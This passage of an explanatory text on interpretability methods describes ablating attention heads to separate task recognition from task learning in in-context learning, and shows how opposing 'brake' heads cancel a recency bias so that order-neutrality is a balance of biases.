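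In a perturbation test, a model may recall the answer to a query and so keep its score whatever happens to the labels. Queries written after the model's training ended avoid this. With older datasets, the experimenter can run the completion test on each query and calculate the loss separately for memorised and other queries.

### Disabling the parts that do the work

An experimenter can also intervene inside an open model. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers typically disable a head by replacing its output with an average, so that the output no longer depends on the particular prompt.

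Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that serve each of the two abilities that Pan and colleagues describe. Let **a** be a head's output at the end of the prompt, **u**_y the vector that the model uses to score label y, and Π**a** the part of the output that lies in the space spanned by the vectors of all the labels. If y* is the correct label, the two scores are

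$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \Pi\mathbf{a} \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^{*} \text{ of } \; \mathbf{a} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{y^{*}} - \mathbf{u}_{y'})}{\lVert \Pi\mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

A head with a high recognition score has a large effect on the label words in general, while a head with a high learning score favours the correct label over the others.

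They disabled the top 3% of recognition heads or learning heads on seven classification datasets with 8 demonstrations, mostly in Llama 3 8B. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were permitted labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels. A prompt test that compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels could miss the loss of recognition altogether, because the model cannot give any other answer.

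The team then combined disabled heads with perturbed prompts, again in a two-by-two design. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, disabling the learning heads hardly mattered, because such texts leave no mapping to learn. Disabling the recognition heads still did great damage. When they replaced the labels with symbols such as "0" and "1", disabling the recognition heads hardly mattered. Unlike either test alone, these interactions provide evidence that a perturbation removed the particular information that a group of heads normally uses.

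The results don't fully support the names of the two groups. The recognition score selects heads that push the output towards label words, so the selection itself partly explains why disabling them stops the model from producing those words. If the model can still use "0" and "1" as labels when these heads are disabled, other heads must recognise the new labels.

### Order-neutrality as a balance

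Gao and Gao traced how their models retrieve a label. In Qwen3-4B, about ninety heads compare the class of the query with the classes of the demonstrations and copy the labels of those that match. These heads favour later demonstrations, which on its own would bias the model towards the last label in the prompt. Another 24 heads, which they call brakes, lower the probability of that label. When they disabled the brakes, the model preferred the last label.

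So the model is insensitive to order on average because two opposing biases roughly cancel. A test on the prompt alone measures only their net effect, so it gives the same result whether the model has no recency bias or a strong one with a correction for it. The difference matters when applying the result to a longer prompt or another model, where the correction may be weaker.

Disabling the brakes also raised the average margin by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88), while disabling 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. If we looked only at the average, the brakes would seem to be a defect.

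The retrieving heads show another way a part can look unused. Disabling any one of them caused a loss of at most 0.09 nats, but disabling twenty together caused a loss of 0.74. Redundancy could explain this, but so could small separate contributions, since twenty losses averaging less than 0.04 would add up to the same total. When Gao and Gao disabled seventeen of the twenty, the margin on prompts with rare words as labels fell by 0.89. Multiplying the output of the other three by four still left the margin 0.46 below normal, so the heads aren't interchangeable. Demonstrations in a long prompt may work in the same way, each adding too little to detect. Perturbing 1, 4, 16 and then all 64 of them would show whether the loss grows in proportion to the number perturbed, as it would with many small contributions, or appears only when nearly all are perturbed, as it would with redundancy.

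Disabling heads has confounds similar to those of perturbing prompts. Gao and Gao kept only the 67 heads they had identified, along with some other components, and replaced the output of all other heads at the query. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the margin on rare-word labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79. Keeping 67 random heads instead gave −0.83, so the test did not distinguish the two sets. When the replacements came from similar prompts, keeping a slightly larger set of identified heads preserved about 60% of the margin, while keeping random heads preserved almost none.

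The findings cover two-class tasks with short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. For those models, the circuit still suggests a useful test that only changes the prompt. A tester can put each label last in half of the prompts and check whether the answers to individual queries follow the last label, even when the average does not change.
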